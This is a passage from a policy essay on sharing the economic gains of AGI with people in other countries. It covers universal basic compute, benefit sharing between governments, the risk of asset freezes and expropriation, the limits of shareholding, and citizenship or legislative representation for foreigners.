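People could also receive computing power to run AI. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power and could use it, sell it or give it away. Growiec and colleagues include state-issued computing power in their survey of policies, but no government is known to guarantee any to foreigners.

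A fixed allotment of computing power would soon lose its value. If the price of computing halved every two years, the allotment would be worth about 97% less after ten years. A guaranteed percentage of the world's computing power would keep its value better, but whoever built the data centres would have to give away part of each new one.

Access to computing power is also more secure if the chips are in the recipient country. The American government could override a contract that lets Kenya use a data centre in Virginia. If Kenya instead owned chips in a government building in Nairobi, it could run an open-weight model on them without anyone's permission. The chips would wear out, however, and the seller might have built in a way to disable them remotely.

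A farmer with no use for her allotment of computing power would probably sell it, so for her it would amount to an unreliable cash payment. But a country that pooled the allotments of 50 million people could reserve enough computing power to keep its hospitals and power grid running during a dispute. This could make the country harder to coerce, which a dividend of equal value would not do by itself.

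### Sharing between governments

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, describes three things governments could share with other countries: the resources for developing AI, such as chips, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; or part of the income from AI.

Some ways of sharing the gains are much easier to take back than others. A government can stop a cash payment or block an account in a day, but it can't delete every copy of an open-weight model or make foreign engineers forget what they have learned. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access can also spread dangerous capabilities. A dominant state that worried about security would therefore have a reason to share mainly what it could take back.

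They also warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce others, and note that officials linked to the Trump administration have supported the spread of American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise argue that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who gets AI's benefits. Poor countries might therefore get less once either side had won.

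A payment is harder to stop if the payer gets something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses benefit sharing as a way to persuade countries to join a safety treaty. If the payments ended, members could stop following the safety rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, in crude terms, as a "payment for genetic resources" deal. Under the protocol, countries that provide plants or microbes for research can claim a share of the benefits. A related fund, opened in 2025, asks large companies that profit from genetic data for 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue.

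These precedents have limits. Contributions to the genetic data fund are voluntary, and the United States has never joined the convention behind the Nagoya Protocol. Malawi also has less to offer in an AI treaty than in a biodiversity treaty, because a drug company might want its plants but nobody needs to pay it to refrain from building superintelligence.

A newer proposal, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), tries to balance wide access with safety. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk help, such as basic digital infrastructure. That would do little to close the income gap, but infrastructure such as fibre cables would remain in place if the agreement collapsed.

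### How the dominant state could take it back

Owning something abroad doesn't guarantee that you can use it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, roughly half of the total. Russia still legally owned the assets but could not sell them or collect the income. In 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from that income.

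Governments have also frozen assets for weaker reasons than an invasion. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion belonging to Afghanistan's central bank. Ordinary Afghans lost the use of this money although they had not chosen the Taliban. The beneficiaries of a national AI fund could likewise lose their dividends because of what their rulers did.

| Design | What the foreign citizen has | How the dominant state could cancel it | What she would keep |
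|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall pledge | A gift, or a contract if the pledge names her as a beneficiary | Nationalise the company or ban payments abroad | Money already paid |
| Shares in a national fund | Property, held by her government | Freeze the shares, dilute them or cancel foreigners' dividends | The fund's assets in other countries |
| Computing power | A contract if the chips are abroad, property if they are at home | Block access or stop selling new chips | Chips at home, if they still work |
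| Transfers between states | A contract held by her government | Leave the agreement | Skills and infrastructure |
| Citizenship | A political right | Change the law, over her objection | Her vote, while elections are honest |

The risk greatly reduces what an income is worth. If *D* is the yearly payment, *r* the interest rate and *h* the yearly chance that the payments stop for good, the income is worth roughly:

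value = D / (r + h)

At an interest rate of 5%, a guaranteed income of $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000. If there is a 5% chance each year that the payments will stop permanently, the income is worth about $10,000.

Bostrom suggests several protections against expropriation. Treaties could protect foreign investors, and companies could spread their data centres across several countries. Foreign governments could also share control of kill switches in the American data centres and use them if the United States seized the company. But he relies heavily on the self-interest of powerful Americans, who would also own shares and would not want to lose them to their own government.

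This protection would fail if the government could treat foreigners differently. If foreigners owned 40% of the company and Congress redirected their dividends to the American shareholders, the Americans' dividends would rise by two thirds, so they might support expropriation. The export order of June 2026 targeted only foreign nationals, and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can already limit what foreign investors own or how they vote.

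If foreigners owned most of a losing state's factories, its government could threaten to retaliate by taking control of them, as Russia did with the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg in 2023. But the threat would be weak if the factories couldn't run without the dominant state's AI.

### Why a shareholder is not an equal

Nonvoting shares would pass only one of the four tests of equal standing, the claim to income. If the AI company declared a dividend and refused to pay the fund in the hypothetical nurse's country, the fund could sue. But the nurse's legal rights would not protect her from the dominant state, which could change the law under which the fund sued. She would have no political voice in decisions about AGI, and the shares would not stop the dominant state from switching off her hospital's AI. They might even make her government more obedient, because it would have more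 to lose.

Voting shares would be of limited help to foreign populations. A fund with 1% of the votes could join other shareholders to replace the company's directors. But the company would still have to obey the dominant state's laws, and owning shares wouldn't give foreigners a vote in electing that state's legislature.

Even citizens can lose a dividend, but they can respond by voting, which foreign shareholders could not do. Alaska's governor roughly halved the payment from the state's oil fund in 2016, to $1,022 per resident. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the money each year, so residents had no automatic right to it. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger payments, though he has not always been able to deliver them.

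### Moving, joining and voting

A right to move to the dominant state would let some people escape second-class status. In "Aliens and Citizens" (1987), the philosopher Joseph Carens compared citizenship in a rich democracy to a feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their prospects. The comparison would fit even better if citizenship came with a share of the income from AGI.

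But AGI would also weaken an important economic argument for open borders, which is that people produce much more after moving to a rich country. If machines did all the work, newcomers would add little to output but would still claim a share of it. Immigration would also take a long time to reach everyone who wanted it. According to Gallup's surveys, about 900 million adults would like to move permanently to another country. If the United States admitted 1% of its population a year, or 3.4 million people, it would need about 265 years to take them all. (Most of them would rather go elsewhere today, but that could change if one country controlled AGI.)

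Migration without citizenship leaves people vulnerable. Citizens of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau can live and work in the United States without a visa, under agreements that also give the United States military rights in their countries. In 1996 Congress made most of these migrants ineligible for federally funded Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and did not restore their eligibility until 2020. They paid taxes during those years but could not vote in federal elections unless they became citizens.

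A route to citizenship would give migrants a vote, and a state can also give the vote to people who stay in their own countries. Since 2011 Hungary has offered citizenship to people of Hungarian descent in neighbouring countries, and more than a million have accepted. In the 2014, 2018 and 2022 elections, the governing party won over 90% of postal votes from abroad. A dominant state might likewise offer citizenship first to foreigners likely to support its government.

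The country that controls AGI could also give foreigners a minority of the seats in its legislature. Suppose the legislature has 500 members, of whom 100 represent foreigners. If the other 400 split 220 to 180, the foreign members decide the result. They have no power when the domestic members agree, and the domestic members might well agree to keep AGI's income for their own country. Powerful countries sometimes accept more generous terms. Germany has about 150 times as many people as Malta but only 16 times as many seats in the European Parliament (96 to six). But a country that controls AGI might have less reason to accept such terms, because it might be able to run the world alone, while Germany could not run Europe alone.

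Foreigners might find it easier to win a right to block certain decisions than an equal vote. The dominant state could create a chamber of foreign representatives and require its consent to cut their countries' dividends, cancel their shares or use force against them. The chamber could not vote itself more money, so it would cost the dominant state's citizens much less than equal votes for foreigners would. Those citizens could still abolish the chamber unless their constitution, or AI that enforced it, prevented them. The chamber would also need honest elections in the losing states, because a delegate chosen by a dictator would not represent the dictator's subjects.
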